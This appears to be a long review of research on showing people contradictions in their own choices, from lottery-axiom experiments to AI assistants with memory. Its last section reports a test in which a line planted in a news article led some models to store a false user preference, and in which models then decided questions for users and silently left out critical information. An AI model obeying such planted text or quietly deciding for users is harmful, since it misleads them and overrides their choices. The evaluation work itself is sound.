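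The analysis covers 643 people, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to five ways of reviewing their estimates:

- one flat at a time,
- one flat at a time, with a price estimate from a statistical model,
- 15 random pairs of flats,
- 15 pairs in which the person's estimates conflicted with how most people would order the two flats,
- 15 pairs chosen in the same way, with a statement that most people would order them differently.

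To find the conflicting pairs, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had 800 other people judge which of two flats was more expensive, then trained a model on the answers to predict the majority's choice. For example, if a participant had priced flat A at $600,000 and flat B at $900,000, but the model predicted that most people would consider A more expensive, the participant might then see A and B together and be able to change both estimates. The same flat could appear in up to three pairs, so participants who reviewed pairs didn't see all of their estimates again.

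| Way of reviewing | Estimates changed, out of those shown | Estimates changed, out of all 30 | Average improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 29% | 29% | Not significant |
| One at a time, with the model's price | 67% | 67% | $104,863 |
| Random pairs | 44% | 29% | Not significant |
| Conflicting pairs | 69% | 39% | $33,132 |
| Conflicting pairs, with the conflict stated | 74% | 43% | $28,054 |

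Asking people to look again achieved little. When people compared random pairs, they made more changes to the estimates on display, but didn't get closer to the real prices. Comparing pairs chosen for conflict improved accuracy and brought different people's estimates closer together, by about $26,000 on average.

Telling people about the conflict did not significantly affect how many estimates they changed or how accurate they became. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that people may have seen for themselves which flat others would consider more expensive, in which case the extra statement gave them no new information. If this holds for choices too, the first message to Mara could be about as effective as a blunter one, since she can see that €60 is less than €100.

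The choice of pairs clearly mattered. In a pilot study, the researchers put all of a person's estimates on one page in order of price, and this worked no better than reviewing them singly or in random pairs. An assistant that showed Mara her whole history and left her to find the conflicts would probably be disappointing too. However, people who saw the conflicting pairs without a statement spent more time on the review than on their original estimates, while those who reviewed the flats singly sped up. That extra time should count against interrupting a user.

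The model's price estimates improved accuracy about three times as much as the conflicting pairs did. The researchers needed real sale listings to build that model, and no comparable data exist for the value of Mara's time. The pairs required only other people's judgements, and they helped because most people's ordering of the flats was usually right. A model trained on those judgements also predicted which flat really had the higher price 88.5% of the time.

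In another pilot, however, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and received algorithmic advice that was right only 58% of the time. This poor advice made their answers more consistent in some cases and less consistent in others, partly because it drew them away from correct predictions. The last row of the taxi table shows the same harm.

A large limitation of *(De)Noise* as evidence for a choice monitor is that its conflicts were between one person's ordering and the majority's, not between two of that person's own decisions. No participant's preferences could have formed a cycle, because 30 prices always put 30 flats in an order. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues leave consistency with a person's own history to future work. They also warn against using their method where differences between people are valuable, since it can push minorities towards the majority's view. Mara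 might be glad to learn that she has misjudged a price, but learning that most renters would pay €60 to save 20 minutes would tell her little about whether she should.

### Sentences that users can correct

To tell a user about a rule it has inferred, the assistant must put its preference model into words. This is easy if the model has two weights, one for rent and one for commuting time, but much harder if it represents each option as thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, as many modern systems do.

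Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe a way to do it. They start from the problem that two options usually differ in many ways at once. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably cares about small classes, not about which name comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model has no reason to favour one explanation over the other. Language models are good at suggesting sensible reasons, so the method uses them to decide which differences deserve attention:

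1. Take a collection of options, such as films, and draw pairs from it.
2. Have a language model write reasons for choosing each option in a pair.
3. Condense the reasons into a short list of named dimensions, such as emotional depth, action and humour.
4. Have the language model judge which of two options has more of each quality, and turn the judgements into scores with the Bradley-Terry model.
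5. For each dimension, find the direction in the original thousands of numbers that best predicts those scores.

The preference model then needs only one weight for each dimension, and every weight has a name. The experiments used ten dimensions. After each choice, the system showed the user the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, with an inference about the user's preference on each. Someone who had just picked *The Color Purple* over the spoof *Meet the Spartans* might see the inference that they like emotional depth.

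Some participants could keep or remove each inference. Others could move it along a five-step scale that, for films, ran from "skip" to "love". Their answers fed back into the model. Write θ for the weights and θ̄ for the weights implied by the user's edits. The system looks for the θ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)|θ|² + (μ/2)|θ − θ̄|².

The middle term discourages extreme weights. The last term pulls the model towards what the user said about themselves in their edits, and μ sets the strength of that pull. If μ is 0, the edits have no effect. As the user makes more choices, the misfit term grows, so the edits count for less.

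Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing between films. Each person made 20 choices in the main task. A third of the participants in each study only made choices. For them, the researchers compared a model using the ten named dimensions with one using ten random directions. For everyone else, they compared a model that used the person's edits with one that used the named dimensions alone.

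| What was added | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Moving inferences along a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The named dimensions brought the largest gain, before anyone had made any edits. Edits usually helped further, mostly when the model had seen few choices, as with an assistant that knows about only two flats. During the sessions the system set the strength of the pull, μ, to 2, but the later analysis of the moral dilemmas found that values between 0.01 and 1 predicted people's choices better, so the system had given too much weight to what people said about themselves, even though it was informative.

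People preferred the edited profiles in every version of the experiment. In the film version, those who kept or removed inferences rated the resulting profile an average of 1.07 points higher on a six-point scale, although it predicted their choices no better. Designers therefore can't treat a user's approval of a profile as proof that it is accurate. The experiment lasted only 10 to 14 minutes for most people, so it can't show whether an edit made today would predict a choice next year.

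### Making the model as easy to change as the decision

In its first message, the assistant asks Mara whether anything changed. Suppose she refused the June flat because it is on a noisy street. If the only button under the message reads "Look at this flat again", she can reopen the decision or close the message, but she can't tell the assistant her reason. The assistant would treat the refusal as evidence that she cares less about commuting, so it would predict her choice less accurately the next time a quiet flat near her office came up.

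If Mara can type "too noisy" in the same place, the assistant can avoid that mistake. So the message should offer three replies that take equal effort: change the decision, keep it, or correct the model. Keeping the decision needs its own reply because she may agree with everything in the message and still not want the flat.

Making it easier to reverse a decision than to correct the model would also distort the record. If reversing a decision takes one tap but correcting the model takes five minutes in a settings menu, some people will change a good decision just to dismiss the message. Their new choice will match the model's prediction, so the model will appear to have been right and its error will go uncorrected.

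If corrections are too easy to make, people could use them to excuse every lapse or to describe the person they would like to be. The results on μ also suggest that edits deserve only moderate weight. An assistant can deal with this by accepting Mara's correction at once and raising the matter again if she keeps renting flats on noisy streets.

### Fitting the support to the person

A single kind of message may not suit everyone. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained a system to choose the type of help for each person and each question. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, given that person's health, goals and tastes. An exercise scientist determined the correct answer to each question. The system could offer no help, an explanation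 without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

Buçinca and colleagues collected data from 142 people who received a random mix of help, then used reinforcement learning to estimate which type of help worked best in each of 64 situations. The situations differed in the person's need for cognition (a personality measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard), how much they had known at the start, how they had done on similar questions, the type of question, and whether the AI's advice was right. The researchers trained one version to maximise correct answers on the current question and another to maximise learning, which they measured with later questions that people answered without help.

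They tested the results on 316 people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people with the accuracy version got more answers right than people who always received a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups also did better than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition answered 75% of questions correctly, compared with 71% for the AI. In the second, people low in need for cognition answered 77% correctly, compared with 73%.

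The accuracy version did well largely because it often withheld help when the AI was wrong. That supports staying silent when an alert is unreliable. Harvard's engineering school describes the system as allowing for the AI model's confidence, but in the 2024 paper, the researchers told the system whether the AI's answer was correct. A real assistant wouldn't have that information, and the researchers acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic. Mara's assistant would have to estimate its own reliability, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

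Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with the version trained for learning than with the accuracy version. The larger experiment found no significant difference, which the researchers think may be partly because it gave people fewer questions to learn from.

In the Harvard data, people high in need for cognition also opened help that was available only on request 52% of the time, compared with 21% for people low in it. LookOut had a similar option that put a red tick on its icon whenever it would have offered help, and the user could ignore the tick. A cue like that would interrupt Mara less than a message. But if the Harvard figures carry over, the people who open the help will mostly be those already inclined to think their decisions through. An assistant meant to catch careless decisions probably has to send some unprompted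 messages.

Leaving out the recommendation doesn't guarantee that people will think more critically. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they were also more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Those explanations were true but irrelevant. For example, if someone's goal was flexibility, the AI might point out that running was the most intense exercise they could manage. Mara's side-by-side message has the same weakness, because both facts are true but the comparison could still be irrelevant.

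The Harvard system relied on a questionnaire and other people's data. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2025) presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about the user and gradually learns which form of support to give them. A personal assistant could do the same if it could measure which messages worked.

The exercise task was scored by the number of correct answers. Mara's choice of flat has no correct answer to check against, and the easiest thing for her assistant to count is how often she changes her mind. If designers trained it to raise that number, it would favour whatever wording most often changed her mind, even when her first decision was sound. Forethought's guardian angel would aim instead for choices that users still endorse later. Mara's assistant could ask her after three months in a flat whether she was glad it had pointed out the inconsistency.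 Her answers would be more relevant than a count of revisions, but she moves so rarely that it would take years to collect enough of them.

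## What people do when shown their own contradictions

After Mara sees the message about March and June, she may change her decision, defend it or just close the message. Economists have studied such reactions for more than fifty years, mostly by showing people that their choices between lotteries break an axiom (a basic rule) of rational choice.

### Arguing about an axiom

Suppose a bag holds 100 numbered tickets and you will draw one. You choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

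| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €1 million | €1 million | €1 million |
| B | Nothing | €5 million | €1 million |
| C | €1 million | €1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | €5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they seem to give no reason to prefer either option in a pair. Without those tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who picks A should also pick C. The principle that a part shared by both options shouldn't affect the choice is one form of the independence axiom.

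People who choose A and D can defend their choices. A guarantees a fortune, and someone who chose B and drew ticket 1 would have thrown it away. With C or D, they would probably win nothing anyway. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the example in the early 1950s. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational person should choose, not only a description of how people do. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory relied on the axiom, first chose as Allais expected, but then changed his mind and wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error.

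Later researchers tested whether other people would react like Savage. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews these experiments. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives arguments for and against several axioms, discussed their choices with them for about half an hour, and let them revise. Most choices followed the axioms, either from the start or after the discussion. However, he may have unintentionally nudged the executives towards the axioms.

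In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. They asked 29 people to make imaginary choices like those in the table, then showed each person an argument against their choices. Breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern afterward. In a second experiment, people rated the argument against the axiom as more convincing, yet most followed the axiom in the Allais problem.

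Researchers repeated the first experiment in 2024 with 147 people who could win real money. About 41% broke the axiom both before and after reading an argument, but many people switched. Of the 60 people who had broken the axiom, 32 followed it after reading an argument in its favour. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading an argument for Allais's side. If a change of mind proved that the first choice was a mistake, those who switched in either direction would have been mistaken at first, even though they started from opposite positions.

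### Choosing the rules first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) confronted people with their own opinions instead of an expert's argument. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants decided which rules they wanted their choices to follow. They saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries, and could either have the rule determine their choice or choose for themselves. Either decision could affect their payment, so someone who disliked a rule had a reason to reject it.

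In the second stage, they made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had picked because earlier participants had often broken the rules on them. One set had three lotteries:

- black, with a 20% chance of $10,
- grey, with a 40% chance of $6,
- white, with a 20% chance of $7.

Black, grey and white were gambles that paid nothing if they lost. Some people chose black when all three were available, but grey when white was removed. This breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that removing an option you didn't want shouldn't change your choice. White is plainly worse than black, so its presence may have made black look good.

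In the third stage, participants saw each conflict between their lottery choices and a rule they had selected, described only as a case where following the rule would have led to a different choice. They could change any of the lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

The last three columns of the table give the share of conflicts that ended in each way. In the few remaining conflicts, people either changed their lottery choices but still broke the rule, or changed both the choices and the rule.

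| Rule | Wanted the rule | Of those, broke it at least once | Kept the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the lottery choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you didn't want changes nothing | 83% | 38% | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 85% | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 43% | 17% | 5% | 66% |
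| Independence: mixing both options with the same third lottery changes nothing | 83% | 75% | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Branch independence: swapping a part that both options share changes nothing | 82% | 24% | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Consistency: make the same choice every time | 85% | 46% | 13% | 0% | 79% |

Selecting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. Across all 468 conflicts, people changed their lottery choices in 47%, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. They caution against comparing the rules closely, because the number and difficulty of the questions varied.

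The participants clearly didn't just follow whatever rules they were shown. To check whether people picked the rules to please the researchers or to avoid making decisions, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A. On average, only 11% selected these control rules, compared with about 85% for the real ones. When people's lottery choices conflicted with a control rule they had selected, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their lottery choices in 20%.

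### Which rules survived a second look

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original data. Someone who broke six rules had counted six times as much as someone who broke one in the original analysis, so they gave each person equal weight for each rule. They also accounted for the tendency of one person's answers to resemble each other. They then tested, for each rule separately, whether people revised their lottery choices to follow the rule more often than its opposite. The difference was statistically significant only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

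For some of the other rules, we can't learn much from this comparison. Only 5% of participants had selected the opposite of consistency, which produced seven conflicts, and Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that an effect is hard to detect with so few. The evidence on independence is much firmer, because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested that rule online with 500 people. People changed their lottery choices in 31% of conflicts with independence and in 31% of conflicts with its opposite, which makes it hard to believe that they were recognising errors.

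Bayle and colleagues suggest that difficulty explains the pattern. The independence axiom involves combining lotteries, and people may not see why their choices violate it even after they are given an explanation. Or they may understand the axiom and reject it in these cases, as Allais did. An assistant would need to respond differently to each group, since a clearer explanation would help only the people who don't understand the axiom.

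Bayle and colleagues also ran an online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people in the United States. As in the original laboratory experiment, people corrected their choices more often to fit the rule than to fit its opposite, but they made both kinds of correction much less often online. By the same measure, the average correction rate for the rule was 71% in the laboratory and 21% online. For its opposite, the rate was 17% in the laboratory and 7% online.

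In the online group, 51% of participants had selected the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory. Some of the online participants had probably not read it carefully. A personal assistant could easily have the same problem. If Mara ticks a box during set-up saying that she wants to value her time consistently, and her later decisions conflict with that, the reason may only be that she ticked the box too quickly.

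### When people have a reason to break the rule

Obviously silly control rules may make an ordinary axiom look more attractive than it would alone. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the control rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". They also chose lotteries that give people an understandable reason to break an axiom, such as this pair, in which a random number from 1 to 100 decides the prize.

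| Lottery | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two lotteries, decided by the same random number from 1 to 100, each offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so choosing the second breaks the dominance rule. But if the number is above 80, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret could choose the second on purpose. In a 1992 experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery.

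At the end, participants could revise everything related to an axiom at once, whether or not they had broken it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up wanting the axiom, and intentional if the person kept it and ended up not wanting the axiom. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional.

About half the participants had a clear overall pattern. Of those, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one intentionally. These percentages exclude the other half of the sample, so they don't show that most people reject the axioms. Initial support ranged from about 40% for the least popular axiom to more than 80% for the most popular.

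How a choice is displayed can affect how often people break an axiom. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, an abstract describing an experiment of the same design, reports that the number of violations changed when the display no longer showed which outcomes of the two lotteries went together. Without the columns in the pair above, people would not see the reason for regret.

People may also depart from a rule out of concern for others. In *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, Tosun and Navarro-Martinez used the same three stages with two economic games, each played by 450 people. In one game, players could keep their money or contribute to a shared pot. Textbook theory recommends contributing nothing, because that earns a player the most whatever the others do, but many people contribute anyway. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez showed participants where their decisions conflicted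 with the rules they had selected, and concluded that most departures from the textbook answer reflected what people wanted. A monitor that treated generosity as a calculation error would therefore have misjudged these players.

### Investing for an imaginary retirement

The experiment by Benjamin and colleagues is closer to a choice monitor, because it showed people pairs of their own decisions without explaining an axiom. In it, 596 Cornell students imagined investing for retirement. Each option determined how much they could spend every year from age 65. In one session they answered 37 questions, many of which described the same investments in different ways.

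A 50% chance of reaching a second stage that offers a 50% chance of a prize is the same as a 25% chance of the prize. Someone who cares only about the amounts and their chances should make the same choice under both descriptions. In the comparison that tested this, 26.1% of choices initially conflicted.

Students then saw two of their conflicting choices side by side and were asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Those who thought the choices should match could say which one they preferred, change their minds and keep both, or reverse both. Students whose choices formed a cycle were asked to rank the options but could refuse. They went through the conflicts and cycles twice, and 237 of the students repeated the whole experiment two to four weeks later.

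For those 237 students, the share of possible conflicts that occurred fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. For cycles, it fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. When the researchers showed them a conflict, the students revised towards consistency 46.0% of the time. Resolving one conflict could have created others, since each choice appeared in several comparisons, but the overall decline shows that this didn't happen much.

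The exception concerned options that people had already given up. A student might reach a decision at age 50 after turning down a safe investment at 35, or face the same decision without ever having had the safe investment. The payoffs from that point on were identical, so standard theory says that the history shouldn't matter. Conflicts of this kind occurred 13.9% of the time at the start and 14.2% at the end. (The paper's introduction names a related principle as the exception, but its detailed results point to this one.)

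Benjamin and colleagues tested one explanation, that giving up a safe sum makes people more willing to take risks afterwards. When students revised their choices, about as many became more cautious as became bolder, which doesn't fit that explanation. Whatever the reason, the history of a decision seems to matter to some people even after they have thought about it. If Mara turned down a cheaper flat last week to keep looking, she may feel differently about today's offer than she would without that history.

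The researchers also measured risk aversion, which is roughly how much money people will give up on average to avoid uncertainty. Their model separated people's attitudes to risk from random error in their answers. The variance of the error fell by about 70%, but average risk aversion showed no clear change.

Students chose risky options slightly more often as the experiment went on. In the model, most of them were willing to take the risks on offer, and their errors mainly made them look too cautious, so they took more risks as they made fewer errors, without any change in their attitude. If the model is right, reconsideration left the typical trade-off alone and made people's choices a better guide to it, which is very useful for a preference model.

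### Seeing one's own bias in a machine

All these experiments present the choices as the person's own. A predicted self presents them as a model's output, which people may judge more harshly. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) tested this in *People See More of Their Biases in Algorithms*. Participants made decisions that could be influenced by irrelevant information, such as a person's race, as well as relevant information, such as user reviews. They then judged how biased the decisions were. Some were shown the decisions as their own, and others as those of an algorithm trained on their decisions.

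People saw more bias in decisions they attributed to an algorithm trained on their own choices than in decisions they attributed to themselves, even when the decisions were identical and the researchers rewarded honest answers. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm's decisions as in other people's. The gap between how they judged themselves and the algorithm appeared for irrelevant influences such as race but not for relevant ones, and it was largest among people who generally thought themselves less biased than others. Participants were also more willing to correct decisions they believed an algorithm had made.

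A judge who would reject the suggestion "you are harsher on these applicants" might accept the same pattern in a model of their own rulings. But the model can reveal a bias only if it contains that bias. Chen's predicted self for judges leaves out legally irrelevant features, which makes it a better standard to compare a ruling with but worse at showing judges their biases. A system could show versions with and without those features and let the judge compare them.

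People may easily see a fault in an algorithm that learned from their decisions because they don't consider the fault their own. If a judge corrects the model's output but goes on deciding as before, the system has improved one decision without changing the judge's mind. A user could also reject an accurate prediction of her own choice by saying that the assistant is biased.

### Does a changed decision mean the first was a mistake?

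Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation of an axiom that the person wouldn't keep after fully understanding the axiom and their own choices. They make the sensible assumption that the revised decision can be trusted because the person has more information when making it. In *(De)Noise*, real sale prices could show whether people's revisions made them more accurate, but there is no comparable record for checking a choice between black and grey.

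People may revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck address this by using neutral wording and the control rules, and by having participants compare their choices with rules they picked themselves. Benjamin and colleagues randomly showed participants pairs of choices that already agreed. Participants changed these only 1.9% of the time, so the question alone didn't pressure them into changing whatever appeared on the screen. They may still have felt pressure when they saw a conflict, because that screen pointed out that they had chosen differently in two questions.

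Benjamin and colleagues also asked participants for their reasons. Only about 1% of those who revised a conflict said they had done what they thought the researchers wanted, compared with 3% of those who didn't revise. This is weak evidence that participants felt no pressure to please the researchers, because people may not notice such pressure or admit to it.

It is hard to tell whether someone who changes a decision is correcting an error or just wants to be consistent. Mara might take the June flat because she realises she judged it badly, or because she dislikes appearing to contradict herself, and the assistant would record the same reply either way. Nielsen and Rehbeck accept that some of their participants may simply have liked their choices to be logical, and their design doesn't separate these people from the rest.

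The second session of the retirement experiment partly tests whether people were uncovering a steady preference or only removing conflicts, because a steady preference should lead to the same final choices in both sessions. Initial choices matched across the two sessions 68.1% of the time and final choices matched 72.2% of the time, a small but statistically significant increase. Conflicts within a session had become rare among the final choices, so most of the gain in consistency did not make choices more likely to match between sessions.

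The main effect of fatigue is that people leave more conflicts unresolved. In the first experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to deal with a given rule and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In another version, keeping a choice for oneself cost $1, so people selected more rules and had more conflicts to review. The share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. If an assistant sends Mara a long list of conflicts and she doesn't respond to the last few, it shouldn't assume she has considered them and decided to keep them.

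Tired or uncertain people can also give in. In the online experiment, people who changed their lottery choices to fit the independence rule first clicked after 28 seconds on average, while those who dropped the rule took 41. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for people with above-average scores. These are only correlations, and Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that a fast answer may reflect a strong preference. Still, if careful thought supported following independence, one would expect the more reflective group to change their choices to fit it more often, but they did so less often.

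The reasons people gave in the retirement experiment also suggest that "mistake" is too simple a description. When they revised a conflict, 45.7% said they had made a mistake at first. Another 9.4% said some of the options were equally good, so they hadn't made an error. A further 38.4% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count this group as people who had come to understand their preferences better. That may be true of many of them, but people would say the same if the procedure had given them a new preference.

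Keeping conflicting choices is just as ambiguous. In 56.8% of such cases, the students said the situations were different enough to justify different choices, and in 24.9% they said they didn't mind which option they got. When they refused to rank options in a cycle, the most common reason was that they didn't know what they preferred. This is another reason for an assistant to ask Mara why she kept or changed a decision. It could also occasionally show her two decisions that agree, to check whether she reverses those too, or ask about a similar trade-off a few weeks later.

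### From lotteries to careers, care and courts

The experiments can't show how often people's ordinary decisions are mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose questions to produce as many violations as possible, and the largest prize was $30. The Cornell students were about 21 on average and were spending imaginary money more than forty years in the future.

Lotteries also remove most reasons to decide differently the second time, because the prizes and chances are on the screen and nobody else is affected. Someone choosing between jobs has to guess what each would be like, and learns more by doing the first one. Two career decisions that look inconsistent may differ because of what the person learned in between.

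Benjamin and colleagues mention a study of a decision with real consequences, in which researchers helped people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, use its website to find the cheapest plan covering their prescriptions. Few wanted to switch. Some had a plan that a relative had chosen for them, and others were satisfied and worried that a new one would be worse in some way they couldn't foresee. The researchers were pointing out a saving rather than a contradiction, but the same reasons would apply to a choice monitor. People can accept that a comparison is correct and still have reasons to leave things as they are.

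In court, the consequences of a decision fall on someone other than the judge. Mara can keep both of her decisions about flats because she bears the consequences herself. If a judge reviews two conflicting asylum rulings and feels comfortable with both, the applicant who lost still has a complaint. The judge also usually can't reopen the earlier ruling, so they can change only the current one, even when the earlier one was the mistake.

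## Conversational assistants that prompt reflection

In the experiments with lotteries and retirement savings, researchers chose which conflicts to show people and wrote the questions in advance. An assistant built on a language model has to choose the conflicts and write the questions itself, using whatever the user has told it. Suppose Mara mentions in June that she turned down a flat that would have cost €60 more a month and saved her 20 minutes. The assistant can respond in four steps, and each can go wrong.

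| Step | What the assistant does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Finds the March conversation in which Mara agreed to pay €100 for the same saving | Its memory holds only a summary, such as "hates commuting", with no record of the other flats |
| Form a hypothesis | Guesses why the decisions differ, perhaps because she has less money now | It mistakes a passing remark for a lasting trait, or silence on a subject for indifference |
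| Ask | "Has your budget changed since March?" | It praises her decision instead, or keeps asking until she gives a definite answer |
| Revise | Learns that she now works from home twice a week, and lowers its estimate of what a short commute is worth to her | It keeps the old note, or talks her into accepting its own explanation |

Assistants with memory save notes about their users and add them to later conversations, so ordinary chats can become a record of a user's choices. Chats often include the user's reasons, which a simple list of choices, such as past leases, wouldn't. But people rarely mention every option they turned down. An interview method such as GATE can use questions to collect the information it requires, whereas memory contains only what came up in conversation.

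### What a month of chat reveals

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) let people inspect what a language model had inferred about them from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties chatted for about a month with a bot called Day and sent it an average of 159 messages each. Day's instructions told it to talk like a curious friend and didn't mention values.

The participants also completed a standard questionnaire with 57 statements, three for each of 19 values such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. They rated how well each statement described them on a scale from 1 to 6. A language model then used the chats to predict their answers. It matched 30% of them exactly and came within one point on 64%. If guesses and answers were both random and evenly spread over the scale, 17% would match exactly and 44% would be within one point, so the model did only modestly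 better than chance.

Participants then compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's. Fifteen thought their own answers represented them better, and five preferred the model's. One of the five had misread some of the questions, and another thought she had picked too many answers in the middle of the scale. For people like these, the model's answers could be a useful check on their own.

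The model often made mistakes because the chats left things out. One man gave 5 out of 6 to the importance of a secure and stable country. The model predicted 2, because he had never brought the subject up. When he read this explanation, he started to agree: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The same could happen to Mara if every flat she had viewed was quiet. She would have had no reason to mention noise, so her assistant might tell her that she doesn't mind it.

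The model also gave too much weight to small details. Another participant had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and the model treated this as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy. A woman had told Day that she lived as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model predicted that she would rate the importance of avoiding shame at 6 and reported 95% confidence, but she had rated it 3. She said she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

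The charts displayed a "Value Conflict" warning when the model's estimate was far from the person's own answers. The warning can result from an error in the model rather than a contradiction in the person. The model's ratings of the three statements about wealth, for example, were inconsistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent answers to related questions are, was 0.60 for the participants and −0.12 for the model. The model seemed to treat the power that money brings as separate from owning expensive things, while people who valued one tended to value the other.

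An assistant could therefore tell Mara that a decision conflicts with her values even though another of its interpretations of the same chats would fit the decision. It could reduce this risk by estimating each value in several ways and not pointing out a conflict when the estimates disagree.

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. That doesn't show that the model understood theirs, and Yun and colleagues distinguish how accurate a profile seems from how accurate it is. They suggest that an assistant give reasons for and against its interpretation, show the messages it relied on, and ask for the user's view before revealing its own. If Mara's assistant asked why she refused the June flat before suggesting that money was the reason, her answer would be better evidence of her motive.

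### When a stored preference decides for the user

Participants in that study could see what the model had inferred, but a note in an assistant's memory can affect answers without the user noticing. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested this with 100 everyday questions and five inexpensive language models, changing only what each model remembered about the user. The test is narrower than HumanAgencyBench (2025), which evaluates support for user agency more generally, but it isolates the effect of memory.

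Twenty of the questions, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, depended on the user's priorities. A good answer to these would explain the trade-off and leave the choice to the user. The models chose for the user in at most 3% of answers when their memory held only the facts of the situation. Cahyono then added one line to their memory: "Prefers short, simple answers". When asked about travelling to Edinburgh with two young children, one model with this note told the user to take the train, gave two reasons for it and made no case for flying.

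In another version, the user asked for a summary of a news article. The article contained a line addressed to AI assistants, meant to make them remember that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Two of the five models saved this as the user's own preference every time.

| Model | Leaves out critical information: facts only | Leaves out critical information: user prefers short answers | Chooses for the user: user prefers short answers | Chooses for the user: after the planted line |
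|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 38% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 33% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 10% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 3% | 0% |

The first two columns of figures cover all 100 questions, and the last two cover only the 20 that depended on priorities. When the preference for short answers led a model to omit something critical, the answer usually didn't indicate that anything was missing.

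The models also turned single remarks into general traits. In one test, the user mentioned in an unrelated chat, such as one about a dinner menu, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in their notes 78 to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Later answers then left out critical information slightly more often, although some of this increase came from having had an earlier chat at all. When Cahyono compared the results with those from the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear for only one model.

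The assistant could end up deciding a question about Mara's values by following her request about style. Suppose she tells it to keep its answers short while she is cooking, and weeks later asks whether to take the June flat. If it replied "No, it's too expensive", it would be brief as she asked but would leave out the trade-off between rent and time. If she then turned the flat down, her choice history would include the refusal as evidence of what she wanted, although the assistant had made much of the decision.

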